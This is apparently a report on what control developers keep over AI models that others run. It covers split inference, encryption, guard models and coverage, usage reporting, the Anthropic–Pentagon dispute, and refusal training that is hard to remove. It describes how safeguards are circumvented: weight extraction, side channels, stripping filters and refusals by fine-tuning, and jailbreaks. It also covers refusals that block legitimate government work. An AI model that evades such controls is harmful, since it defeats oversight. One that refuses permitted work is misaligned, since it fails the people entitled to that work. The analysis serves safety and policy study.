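A language model is a stack of layers, each of which turns one long list of numbers into another. In split inference, the operator runs the first layers and sends the resulting numbers to the developer. The developer runs the layers it has kept and sends the results back, and the operator runs the remaining layers to get the next token. This exchange repeats for every token, because each token depends on the ones before it.

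Those trips add up. If a message takes 40 milliseconds to reach the developer's server and come back, an answer of 1,000 tokens spends

1,000 × 0.04 seconds = 40 seconds

on travel alone. If the model would otherwise take 20 seconds over that answer, the user now waits a full minute. A nearer server would help, and so would a method that settled several tokens per trip: with four tokens each time, the travel takes 10 seconds. Casper and colleagues regard some overhead as unavoidable, and call for designs that send fewer and smaller messages.

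In return, the developer gets back much of what a hosted service offers. It can check accounts and cut off an operator immediately by no longer answering its requests. The operator can fine-tune or replace its own layers, but they are useless without the ones the developer holds. However, the operator loses the ability to work offline, and its privacy isn't guaranteed, because the numbers it sends may reveal something about the prompt. Much of the existing research on split models is about keeping those inputs private.

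The main weakness is that the operator can try to rebuild the layers the developer has hidden. If those layers sit in the middle of the model, the operator sees exactly what goes into them and what comes out. A single 1,000-token answer gives the operator 1,000 input-output pairs for training substitute layers. Casper and colleagues report that attackers can easily reconstruct small hidden portions of a model. Researchers do not understand well how much harder this gets with larger models, or when the developer hides more layers.

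The developer can make reconstruction harder by keeping more layers, but then it has to do more of the computing for every user. If it keeps nearly all of them, it is running a hosted service with added delay.

### Calculating without decrypting

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. In a toy example, someone disguises 5 as 105 and 7 as 207 by adding the secret numbers 100 and 200. A stranger can add the disguised numbers and get 312 without knowing what they stand for. The owner of the secrets then subtracts 300 to get the right answer, 12. Real schemes are much more secure and also handle multiplication, so in principle a computer can run a whole neural network on encrypted numbers.

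Casper and colleagues describe a scheme in which a developer would publish an encrypted model but keep the ability to encrypt prompts in a form the model can process. Operators would do the heavy computing on their own machines, but they would have to ask the developer to encrypt each prompt, and the developer could refuse. In the simplest version, the developer would also have to decrypt the answers, because a key that decrypted them would also decrypt the weights. The developer could then filter every answer, but operators would lose the privacy that leads many people to run their own models.

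Large language models are too big for this for now. In practice, existing systems can handle models with tens of millions of weights. If 50 million is typical, Qwen3.5 is about 8,000 times larger, and a model with a trillion weights would be 20,000 times larger. Developers of the leading closed models don't publish their sizes, but Clifford and colleagues noted in 2024 that some models already had more than a trillion weights. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) compared trusted execution environments with homomorphic encryption and several other methods, and concluded that trusted execution environments were the only practical way to protect a running language model.

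### How an operator could still get the model

Trusted execution environments therefore need the most careful scrutiny. They were mostly built to protect a customer's data from a cloud company, whose staff would have to break into their own employer's machines to get it. When the developer is the one who needs protection, the possible attacker owns the building and can open the server and take as long as it likes.

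NVIDIA states that its design doesn't cover physical attacks or side channels, which leak information through traces such as timing. Cohere's *Security Model*, written for a service that protects customers' data, lists both among its remaining risks. Researchers have long known of attacks that extract secrets from trusted execution environments through side channels or through flaws in how processors run instructions ahead of time.

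A bank with a contract and a reputation is unlikely to try any of this, but the developer has to worry about its least trustworthy customer. If every customer has the same weights, one successful attack is enough to release them to everybody, just as one leak is enough with gated downloads. Encryption still makes each leak much less likely, because an attacker who gets access through a stolen disk or a careless employee also needs skill and the right equipment.

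The developer also has to trust the chip maker. NVIDIA fuses a private signing key into each graphics chip during manufacture, and the whole chain of attestation depends on that key. Cohere, for example, relies on services run by NVIDIA and Intel to check the attestation reports from its machines. If signing keys leaked, or a government forced a manufacturer to approve a false report, a developer could unknowingly send the key to its weights to an unprotected machine. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security analysis of NVIDIA's protected mode, called the mode a major step forward but found that its proprietary components still make it hard for outsiders to analyse.

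Even if the lock is perfect, the operator can use the model's answers to train another model to imitate it. None of the four designs prevents this. A developer that runs its own service can look for accounts that send a suspiciously large and varied set of requests, but under NVIDIA's design it sees no requests. An output filter inside the protected area would help somewhat, because the copy would have few forbidden answers to learn from. The copy would still learn much of the model's general skill, and its owner could then fine-tune it without restrictions.

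### A locked model as a step towards an open one

Supporters of open weights can fairly object that a locked model isn't open. Researchers can't examine its weights, nobody can adapt it without the developer's permission, and users lose access if their key is disabled. Clifford and colleagues add that tying models to particular hardware could shut out people who can't afford that hardware.

Casper and colleagues accept that locked models aren't open-weight in the usual sense, because users can't run the full model independently. They discuss locking as an intermediate step in a staged release. If the weights were encrypted, the developer could complete the release simply by publishing the key, which would make every copy already in circulation open.

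A stage before release should let the developer change its mind and learn how people use the model. With encrypted copies, the developer can still change its mind as long as no one breaks the hardware's security, but it learns little about use because it doesn't see what customers ask or what the model answers. When Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights, it could monitor requests on its own servers. It would have learned much less from encrypted copies in other companies' data centres. Split inference would reveal more than encrypted copies, but a hosted service reveals more still and is simpler to run. Hosted access is therefore usually the better stage for a developer that plans to publish its weights anyway.

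The case for locking is stronger when a developer does not intend to publish the weights. A hospital that can't send patient records to an outside service may have no lawful way to use a closed model. With a locked copy on its own machines, the hospital could use the model, though researchers and hobbyists would gain nothing.

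## Do filters and monitors work when another party runs the model?

Special hardware can force an operator to keep a filter, but few models run that way. Most operators who want a filter have to install it themselves. Several developers now publish guard models for them to use, which are separate classifiers that label the main model's prompts and answers as safe or unsafe.

### How a guard model reaches a verdict

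Meta's Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion weights and runs on a single graphics chip. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, the operator's software sends it a list of forbidden categories, such as violent crimes and indiscriminate weapons, then the conversation, then an instruction to judge only the last message. The guard model returns "safe", or "unsafe" with the codes of the categories involved. When it checks an answer, it also receives the user's question for context.

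The operator's software then acts on the filter's verdict, for example by blocking the answer. Filtering prompts stops harmful requests before the main model responds, while filtering answers gives the model a chance to respond safely. According to Meta's *Llama-Guard-4-12B*, filtering prompts prevented more violations in some internal tests than filtering answers did, but also led to more refusals.

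Shieldstral, which the French company Mistral released in July 2026, has only 3 billion weights. It answers one yes-or-no question at a time, such as whether a text promotes violence. *Shieldstral* (2026) turns the model's raw scores for the words "yes" and "no" into a single number between 0 and 1:

s = e^(yes score) / (e^(yes score) + e^(no score)).

The software flags the text if s is above 0.5. With raw scores of 2 for "yes" and 1 for "no", s is about 0.73, so the software flags it. An operator annoyed by false alarms could raise the threshold to 0.8, and the same text would pass.

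Qwen3Guard, from the Chinese company Alibaba, labels content as safe, unsafe or "controversial". The third label is for cases where reasonable policies differ, and operators choose whether to treat those as safe or unsafe. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) also describes a version that checks each token as the main model produces it, so the software can cut off a harmful answer partway through.

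With gpt-oss-safeguard, the operator writes its own policy in ordinary language, and the guard model reasons about the policy before giving a verdict. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives the example of a gaming forum, which could use it to find posts about cheating. The operator can change the policy without retraining the model, but the reasoning is slow and expensive. In its own services, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to flag suspicious content and a reasoning model to review it. Even so, safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of all computing in some recent launches. A careless operator might skip the filter just to save money.

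### How often guard models are wrong

A filter's recall is the share of harmful texts it catches, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless texts it flags. Meta reports that Llama Guard 4 has 69% recall and an 11% false-alarm rate on English answers, but 43% recall and a 3% false-alarm rate in seven other languages.

Most developers instead report F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged texts that really are harmful:

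F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0 3B* compares several guard models on the same tests. The table gives their F1 scores on prompts that people sent to a chatbot (ToxicChat), models' answers (WildGuardTest) and prompts in 28 languages (RTP-LX).

| Guard model | Weights | ToxicChat | WildGuardTest | RTP-LX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral | 3 billion | 84.1% | 80.4% | 70.3% |
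| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 20 billion | 79.8% | 80.7% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 8 billion | 75.6% | 79.6% | 67.3% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 51.0% | 66.8% | 43.9% |

Mistral has an interest in the result, and the comparison is a little unfair to Llama Guard, which Meta trained on a different definition of harm. Scores depend heavily on that definition. The largest Qwen3Guard model scores 82.8% on ToxicChat when it treats controversial prompts as safe and 68.9% when it treats them as unsafe. On Aegis, another test, the stricter setting scores higher, 91.4% to 76.0%.

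Applying several policies at once is harder still. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) counted a text as correct only if the model got every policy right, and the two models scored 46.3% and 43.6%. OpenAI adds that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can do better than one that reasons from a written policy.

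The false-alarm rate can't be calculated from F1 alone, but it can sometimes be calculated from other metrics. On one validation set, Shieldstral had 87.7% accuracy, 89.7% precision and 86.4% recall. Together, these figures imply that about 52% of the texts were harmful and that the model flagged about 11% of the harmless ones.

A filter with Llama Guard's English figures would raise many false alarms in ordinary use. If 100 out of 10,000 answers were harmful, it would catch 69 of them but also flag 1,089 harmless answers, so only about 6% of its alarms would be right. The false-alarm rate is probably lower on everyday traffic, because test sets tend to contain many borderline cases. But even at 1%, the filter would flag 99 harmless answers along with the 69 harmful ones. Operators with no bad intentions therefore have a reason to loosen or drop a filter.

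### Leaving the filter out

A guard model works only if the operator's software sends it each text and acts on its verdict. A hostile operator can use software that does neither, which takes no training and doesn't make the main model any worse.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) sorts safeguards by how much control the developer needs over the infrastructure that runs the model. Filters need more control than safeguards built into the weights, so they can't constrain someone who can use the weights directly.

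Stable Diffusion, an image generator, was an early example. When Stability AI and its partners released the weights in August 2022, the accompanying software included a safety checker that compared each finished picture with a short list of mostly sexual concepts and withheld any picture that matched too closely. Users could disable the checker with a small change to the code, and instructions soon spread. Some users did this to make pornography, and others because the checker was withholding harmless pictures. For the next major version, Stability AI filtered explicit images out of the training data, a change that users could not reverse by editing the surrounding code.

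The checker still worked for businesses that wanted it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes add-on safeguards like this one as trivial to disable, but useful against accidents and unsophisticated users. It also describes them as components that other companies can build into their products.

### How coverage limits a good filter

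A filter's total effect depends on how much harmful output actually passes through it:

share blocked = detection rate × share of harmful outputs that reach the filter.

If 90% of harmful outputs pass through operators who keep a filter on, a filter that catches 95% of them, which is better than most of the figures above, blocks about 86% of all harmful outputs (0.95 × 0.90). If only 5% pass through such operators, the same filter blocks 4.75% (0.95 × 0.05), and improving its catch rate to 99% would raise that only to 4.95%.

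When other parties run the model, the share of operators who keep the filter on can be a very misleading measure of how much harmful output it blocks. Suppose 950 of 1,000 operators keep it on. Without it, each of their models would produce ten harmful outputs a month, mostly because of mischievous users, for a total of 9,500. The other 50 operators are hostile and run the model without the filter, and they produce 3,600 harmful outputs each, or 180,000 in total. Even if the filter blocks all 9,500, it stops only about 5% of the harmful outputs, although 95% of operators use it.

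Nobody knows the true coverage for any open-weight model. Hugging Face's page for Llama Guard 4 showed about 155,000 downloads in a month, compared with more than 3 million for the larger gpt-oss model. This is weak evidence of low coverage, because one downloaded copy can serve millions of people and operators can choose other filters. A filter can also reduce coverage if the people it blocks move to an operator that doesn't have one.

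Improving the guard model and reducing its false alarms is worthwhile when the operator is cooperative. When the operator is careless, the developer gains more from a filter that needs little compute and is on by default. Neither approach works against a hostile operator, so a developer worried mainly about deliberate misuse shouldn't count the filter as protection.

### One model, with and without its service

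The same model can therefore be much safer as a hosted service than as a download. The safety nonprofit SaferAI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks it was given. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* notes that Z.ai can add protections to its own service, but that these disappear once someone runs the weights elsewhere. Closed models also have weaknesses, but their developers can patch them. The article mentions hundreds of universal jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards on many subjects) in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

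The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own cloud servers. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI warns that tests of Z.ai's service might give different results, especially tests of safeguards. For the American models, CAISI tested the public services with any filters their developers had added. Its safeguard results therefore compare refusal training alone with refusal training plus any filters.

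The comparison is fair for judging which model is easier to misuse, because a hostile operator would also run GLM-5.2 without Z.ai's filters. It could be unfair to Z.ai's hosted service, which may block requests that the unfiltered model answers. It also understates what a determined operator could do with the downloaded model, because CAISI did not remove the model's refusal training. CAISI therefore calls its results a lower bound.

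### Monitoring on somebody else's cloud

Filters work better when a cloud company hosts a closed model, because they run on the company's machines, where even a hostile customer can't remove them. The developer's main loss is its own view of the traffic.

AWS has changed Bedrock's monitoring rules several times. It used to rely on automated classifiers, with no human review and no stored prompts or answers. It could send model developers the classifiers' statistics, which might have shown a rise in requests for violent content, for example, without revealing what anyone had written. AWS now stores all traffic for Fable 5 and 5.1, but for OpenAI's closed models it stores only what a classifier flags. OpenAI's gpt-oss models are exempt from that rule, perhaps because customers who objected could run them on their own hardware.

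Customers can set their accounts to keep no data, but AWS then blocks any model that requires retention. Eligible customers can ask for an exemption for OpenAI's models.

The developer's usage policy still applies on Bedrock, and AWS tells customers that the developer can sometimes approve an exception. But AWS enforces the policy. It first emails the customer to ask about a likely violation, and a customer that doesn't reply can lose access. The developer's clearest power is to ask AWS to cut off every user of a model, which works in an emergency but is a poor way to deal with one bad customer. InfoQ reported that Anthropic did this with the two models to comply with the June export directive on Bedrock.

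Google and Microsoft also host Claude, and Anthropic applied its retention rule to customers on both clouds whose data had previously been deleted immediately. On Google's cloud, requests to Fable 5 failed until customers turned on data sharing for their projects. On Microsoft's cloud, customers accepted Anthropic's terms when they set up the model.

Splitting the monitoring among cloud companies makes it harder to detect a group that uses several of them, even if each company monitors well. Anthropic uncovered the biology platform by connecting one blocked request to many accounts. If a similar group spread its work over three clouds, each company would see about a third of it, and the developer might see none.

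In September 2026, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* proposed a compromise that keeps the records in cloud storage the customer controls, and The Stack reports that Anthropic's systems can still check them for misuse. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that customers can choose to have software do all of the review and can hold the encryption keys themselves. Anthropic plans equivalent controls on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds.

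The customer could presumably delete its records or withdraw the keys. But Anthropic or its cloud partner still controls the servers that run the model, and could stop serving a customer whose records went missing.

### Reports from the operator's machines

For a self-hosted model, the nearest substitute is usage reporting, in which the operator's software sends information back to the developer. A modest report might contain the number of requests, the model version and how often the filter raised an alarm in each category. The developer could notice from this that a new version triggers far more self-harm alarms than the last one, or that half its customers never installed a patch. Finding a fault like GPT-4o's flattery would probably require samples of real conversations, or at least users' ratings.

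A file of weights contains only data, so it can't send anything by itself. Any reporting has to be built into the software that runs the model, which often comes from someone other than the model's developer. For example, vLLM, a popular open-source program for running language models, sends anonymous details of the hardware and the type of model to its own maintainers by default, though operators can turn this off. Mistral recommends vLLM for running its guard model, Shieldstral. *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral* confirms that Mistral offers no hosted version, so the company has no traffic of its own to learn from about how the model performs in use.

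Many operators host a model so that nobody else learns what they do with it. A law firm can't send a developer its clients' questions, and even a count of requests by category could reveal that a company is preparing for a lawsuit. Businesses objected to data sharing for Fable 5 even though they were already sending their data to a cloud company, which indicates how strongly they feel about this. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that Anthropic backed away from the policy within three months.

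An operator without an internet connection can't send live reports. It could agree to export a monthly summary, but the developer would then learn about a dangerous fault weeks late.

A hostile operator can block usage reports or, worse, send false ones, since it controls the software that writes them. The developer can't infer much from missing reports either, because a hospital behind a firewall, a laptop on a plane and a criminal group all look the same from outside. Usage reports are good for finding faults that affect willing customers, but they are nearly useless for measuring misuse because the operators most likely to misuse the model are the least likely to report honestly.

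## What control remains over a closed model on a customer's own network?

A customer with an isolated network can prevent the developer from seeing any prompts or answers, and may have good reason to. In 2026, a dispute involving such a customer put Anthropic and the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) in two federal courts. Anthropic wanted to keep two limits on how the military used Claude, and the department feared that Anthropic could enforce them by interfering with the model. The court papers show in unusual detail what a developer can still do after delivering a closed model.

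### How Claude reached classified networks

Anthropic offered Claude to US defence and intelligence agencies through partners. In November 2024 Palantir, which builds data-analysis software for armies and intelligence agencies, announced that it would provide the model to them on AWS's servers. Palantir later built Claude into some of its defence work. By February 2026 Claude was the only AI model on the military's classified systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic's Claude After Trump Blacklists AI Firm*. In March, CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reported that the military was using Claude in the war on Iran.

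Since March 2025 the department had used Claude Gov, a group of models Anthropic made for national-security customers. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes Anthropic's role as small. Anthropic hands a model to the department or to a main contractor. The cloud companies and the department then test it with prompts that resemble real work. Anthropic does not run or supervise those tests.

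### Three kinds of restriction

The D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) lists three kinds of restriction on Claude, the first being behaviour trained into the model. Anthropic has trained Claude not to help make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. It also trains Claude on a "constitution", a set of principles such as weighing helpfulness against harm and respecting privacy. As with all refusal training, the effects are in the model's weights, so they stay with the model when it runs on a customer's network.

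The California court also counts three layers of protection and compares the commercial Claude with Claude Gov. The second layer is software that monitors the model in use. On the commercial service, it can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. On Claude Gov, it can't block anything and only gives each prompt a risk score, which Anthropic can't see.

The third layer is the usage policy, which customers accept by contract. By January 2026 the version for the military allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon finds and attacks targets without a human decision. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce either ban.

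Training is probably also a poor way to enforce the two bans. A model that receives a list of names and travel records can't easily distinguish an analyst following one foreign suspect from a program working through a whole American city. On a hosted service, an investigator could connect the requests and see the pattern. On the department's network, only the department could do that, so the bans depended almost entirely on the contract.

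Trained-in refusals can also hinder legitimate work. Commercial Claude may decline to handle classified documents, so Anthropic trained Claude Gov to accept them. In 2025 the commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Anthropic and its partners then worked with the government to adapt the model to the agency's needs.

### How the dispute began

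In autumn 2025 the two sides were negotiating over GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to decide whom to kill, and that surveillance law predated what AI can do with large amounts of data about Americans.

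The department answered that the law already sets the limits and a supplier shouldn't add its own. Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to either ban. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed with the appeals court on 22 April, denies that the company ever wanted a role in approving operations and says it offered contract language disclaiming any such veto.

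Matters got worse after an Anthropic executive, talking to one of the department's software suppliers, questioned Claude's use in an overseas operation. Press reports in the court record identify the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to the use, but officials had begun to ask whether they could rely on Claude.

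On 24 February the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and in early March Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes.

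### What Anthropic could do after delivery

Michael justified the designation in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model might contain back doors.

Anthropic replied that none of this was possible under the existing arrangements. Once the department had deployed a model, the company could not see how anyone used it, log in to it, alter it or shut it down remotely. The model's weights stayed the same until someone replaced them, and Anthropic couldn't send out a small patch as an ordinary software company would. It would have to train a new model, which the department would test before using, so Anthropic could influence a model only before deployment.

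In the California case, the government gave up much of its original argument. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. His next declaration, a week later, discussed only the risk from new versions. The government later wrote that real-time access to a deployed model was not its "true concern". It now worried about "model poisoning", in which Anthropic would secretly build unwanted behaviour into an update.

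In the appeals court, Michael still listed ways Anthropic could affect a model after delivery, including through Anthropic engineers with security clearances. Anthropic answered that these engineers could access a deployed model only with the department's permission and under its supervision. MeriTalk's *Appeals Court Judges Appear Split on Anthropic Case* reports that the government's lawyer was still arguing in May that Anthropic could interfere with critical operations.

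The concern about updates is more reasonable than the one about a kill switch. A developer decides what goes into a new model, and no set of tests can cover every situation the model might face in a war. At the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas said that AI would be totally different in three months, so good experience with the current model would be weak evidence about the next one. But this concern applies to every supplier. The government conceded in California that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" model, and its case there depended on whether it could trust Anthropic.

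### Why trained-in refusals counted as manipulation

On 25 September 2026 the appeals court voted two to one to uphold one of the two designations. That designation was made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which lets an agency exclude technology that poses a supply-chain risk. The Act defines this as the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product's design or operation, so as to disrupt or manipulate how it works.

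Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, reasoned that Anthropic changes Claude's design by training it, and does so deliberately to stop Claude from performing certain tasks. The majority considered this manipulation in the ordinary meaning of the word. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), Katsas called the manipulation a "certainty" because Anthropic openly says that it trains Claude this way.

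Anthropic had argued that "manipulate" should be read in light of the nearby words "sabotage" and "maliciously", and so covers only hostile and secret acts. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority disagreed, finding that the word does not always imply bad intent and that the statute applies to what a supplier does to a product, regardless of why. Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but this did not change the result.

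MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas as writing for the majority that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". The D.C. Circuit reasoned that the department could therefore reasonably worry that a critical defence system would fail to engage when needed, citing tasks that Claude had refused for government users and the uncertainty over the overseas operation.

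This evidence is a fairly weak guide to how Claude Gov would behave. The CDC's problem arose with the commercial model, and Anthropic helped to resolve it. In the overseas operation, nobody has shown that Claude refused anything, and Amodei had withdrawn any doubt before the designation. The majority's point about the future is stronger. A company that believes a use is wrong could train its next model to refuse it, rather than only banning it by contract.

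Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress wanted to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and was not thinking of an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the Secretary's demands or risk being called a national-security threat.

Her concern extends well beyond Anthropic, because refusal training is normal practice among leading developers. If any deliberate restriction on what a model does counts as manipulation, almost every closed model meets that part of the definition. The statute still requires the department to find that exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. How much those conditions protect a developer depends on how closely judges examine the department's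 findings.

### The California ruling

A month earlier, on 27 August, Judge Rita Lin had struck down the other designation. That designation rested on an older statute, section 3252 of the law governing the armed forces, which covers only the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Lin held that this means covert acts and hacks. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly and argued for them in months of polite emails, and she did not think stubborn bargaining alone was a reason to expect sabotage from a supplier. Anthropic pointed out in its appeal brief that a real saboteur would have quietly accepted the department's terms.

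The appeals court said that both readings could stand because the 2018 statute refers to "any person" where section 3252 refers to "an adversary". The two courts disagree more directly about the government's motive. Lin found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them in public. The appeals court found that the department had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term.

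Neither ruling required the department to keep using Claude, which it was already replacing. MeriTalk reported that the department had completed about two-thirds of the transition by June and was putting OpenAI's and Google's models on its classified networks. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described early use of "military-tuned" models from other developers. After the appeals court's ruling, the department said it had stopped using all Anthropic products, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*.

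Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

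### OpenAI's agreement with the same customer

On 27 February, the day of Hegseth's deadline, OpenAI reached its own agreement to put models on the department's classified systems. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three prohibited uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social-credit scores. The first two closely match Anthropic's limits.

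OpenAI's technical arrangement is quite different. Its models run only in the cloud, not on drones or other devices in the field. OpenAI runs the safety stack around them and can update its classifiers. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances work with the department. The table compares this arrangement with the court record on Claude Gov.

| Control | Claude Gov | OpenAI's agreement, as OpenAI describes it |
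|---|---|---|
| Trained-in refusals | Yes, adjusted for government work | Yes |
| Filters and monitors | A monitor that scores prompts but can't block them | Classifiers that OpenAI runs |
| Developer's view of use | None | Through the safety stack and cleared staff |
| Changes after deployment | Only by supplying a new model | OpenAI can update the safety stack |
| Contract | Bans two uses outright | Allows all lawful purposes, with clauses on weapons and surveillance |

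OpenAI says these arrangements make its limits easier to enforce than Anthropic's were. That is plausible for filters and visibility, because running a classifier lets a developer block requests, which a usage policy alone does not. But this is OpenAI's own account of a classified system, and the public can't check what the classifiers block, how much the cleared staff see, or what happens when they object.

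The contract is the weaker part. The published text says the department may use the system "for all lawful purposes". It prohibits the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so the clause doesn't require human control beyond what those rules already require. OpenAI says later changes in law or policy wouldn't loosen the limits, because the contract refers to the rules as they exist today. But in the published extract, only the directive on autonomous weapons is cited with a date.

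The first version's surveillance clause also relied heavily on existing law. On 2 March OpenAI announced additional wording that prohibits deliberate tracking of Americans, including with personal data the government has bought. The department also affirmed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. This is an improvement, though words like "deliberate" and "intentionally" leave room for argument about data the system collects incidentally.

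Amodei was much harsher. In an internal memo that reached the press, he called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the department of lying about the dispute. He was writing about a rival that had just taken a customer from him, so his verdict warrants the same caution as OpenAI's praise of its own contract. But part of his technical criticism is sound. OpenAI argues that its models can't power fully autonomous weapons because that would require running them on devices in the field. This rules out a drone that has lost its connection, but not obviously a system that sends images to a data centre and fires when it receives an answer. The contract and the classifiers would have to prevent that use.

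The department's choice looks odd if it mainly worried that a supplier could interrupt an operation, because OpenAI's classifiers can presumably block a request during one, while Anthropic had no such control. The department may have cared more about who has the final say in principle, and OpenAI had accepted use for "all lawful purposes". Cloud hosting also means that a unit with no connection can't use the model.

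### What the developer keeps, and what the customer needs

On a truly isolated network, the developer has three means of control: training behaviour into the model before delivery, writing limits into the contract, and deciding whether to supply a newer model. The trained behaviour depends on the customer not changing the weights.

Withholding updates is a slow and often weak form of control. The old model keeps working, as Claude did for months after the break. AI improves so fast that the customer will eventually want a newer model, but it can get one from a competitor. The government can also try to take this choice away from the developer, as Hegseth threatened to do to Anthropic by using the Defense Production Act.

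The customer's main argument is reliability. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, who filed a brief supporting the government in the appeals court, objects to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of mission-critical AI reserves control over lawful uses. Even rare refusals can add up in long tasks. Suppose a model wrongly refuses one request in 1,000 and a planning task needs 200 requests. If the refusals are independent, the chance of at least one interruption is

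1 − 0.999^200 ≈ 0.18,

or nearly one task in five. Real refusals cluster around particular subjects. Most tasks would therefore run smoothly, but the interruptions would fall mainly on work involving weapons, intelligence and cyberattacks, which is much of what a military does. Clustering also makes the problem easier to find, because testers know where to look.

Isolation helps the customer because the developer can't change the model after delivery, so the version that passed the tests stays in use. A hosted model may suddenly become more restrictive after a classifier update, as could happen under OpenAI's agreement.

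A developer has a stronger argument for limiting a model's use when the model runs on an isolated network. OpenAI was able to correct a flattering version of GPT-4o within days of releasing it. Anthropic would not have seen such a fault in Claude Gov and could not have corrected it that quickly. A developer in that position has to decide before delivery which uses the model isn't ready for. Amodei made this kind of argument in January, when he told the department that the proposed limits came from knowledge of how the models fail and were not meant to second-guess how it ran operations. The argument is good for autonomous weapons, where the question is largely whether the model works, but less convincing for surveillance, where a more capable model would make Anthropic's worry worse and elected legislators have a better claim than a company to set the rules.

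Both sides could have reduced the uncertainty without a ban. Anthropic suggested acceptance criteria for new models, operational controls for particular uses, and restrictions limited to systems that might plausibly involve autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. With acceptance criteria, the department could list the tasks a model must perform and reject any version that refuses them. It would then find most unwanted refusals before an operation depended on the model, although a carefully hidden one might still go undetected.

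## Can trained-in refusals be made to survive modification?

Unlike a filter, trained-in refusals are part of the model's weights, so a hostile operator can remove them only by modifying the weights. This is quick and cheap with ordinary refusal training, so researchers have been looking for training methods that are harder to undo.

### Why ordinary refusals come off easily

Language models seem to gain most of their knowledge during initial training on trillions of tokens of text, according to research that Casper and colleagues cite. Refusal training comes later, uses far fewer examples and mostly changes whether the model answers a question about, say, growing a dangerous virus. An attacker only has to reverse this small, recent change in behaviour, not teach the model virology.

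Researchers usually measure the effort needed to remove a model's refusals in fine-tuning steps. Each step runs the model on a small batch of examples, compares the results with the desired answers, and adjusts the weights slightly. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2024) cites several earlier studies in which a few steps removed a model's refusals. Another study removed them by cutting out small parts of the network.

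Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals by accident. A company might fine-tune a model on thousands of polite answers to customers' questions, with no refusals among them. This training rewards the model only for answering, so it may become more willing to answer dangerous questions too. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning on harmless data made models more helpful with harmful requests while barely affecting their other abilities.

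### Planning for the attacker's move

A developer that wants lasting refusals has to choose the weights with the attacker's next move in mind. In mathematical terms, it wants to

choose θ to minimise the maximum of H(a(θ)) over all attacks a in A(B), while keeping U(θ) ≥ u.

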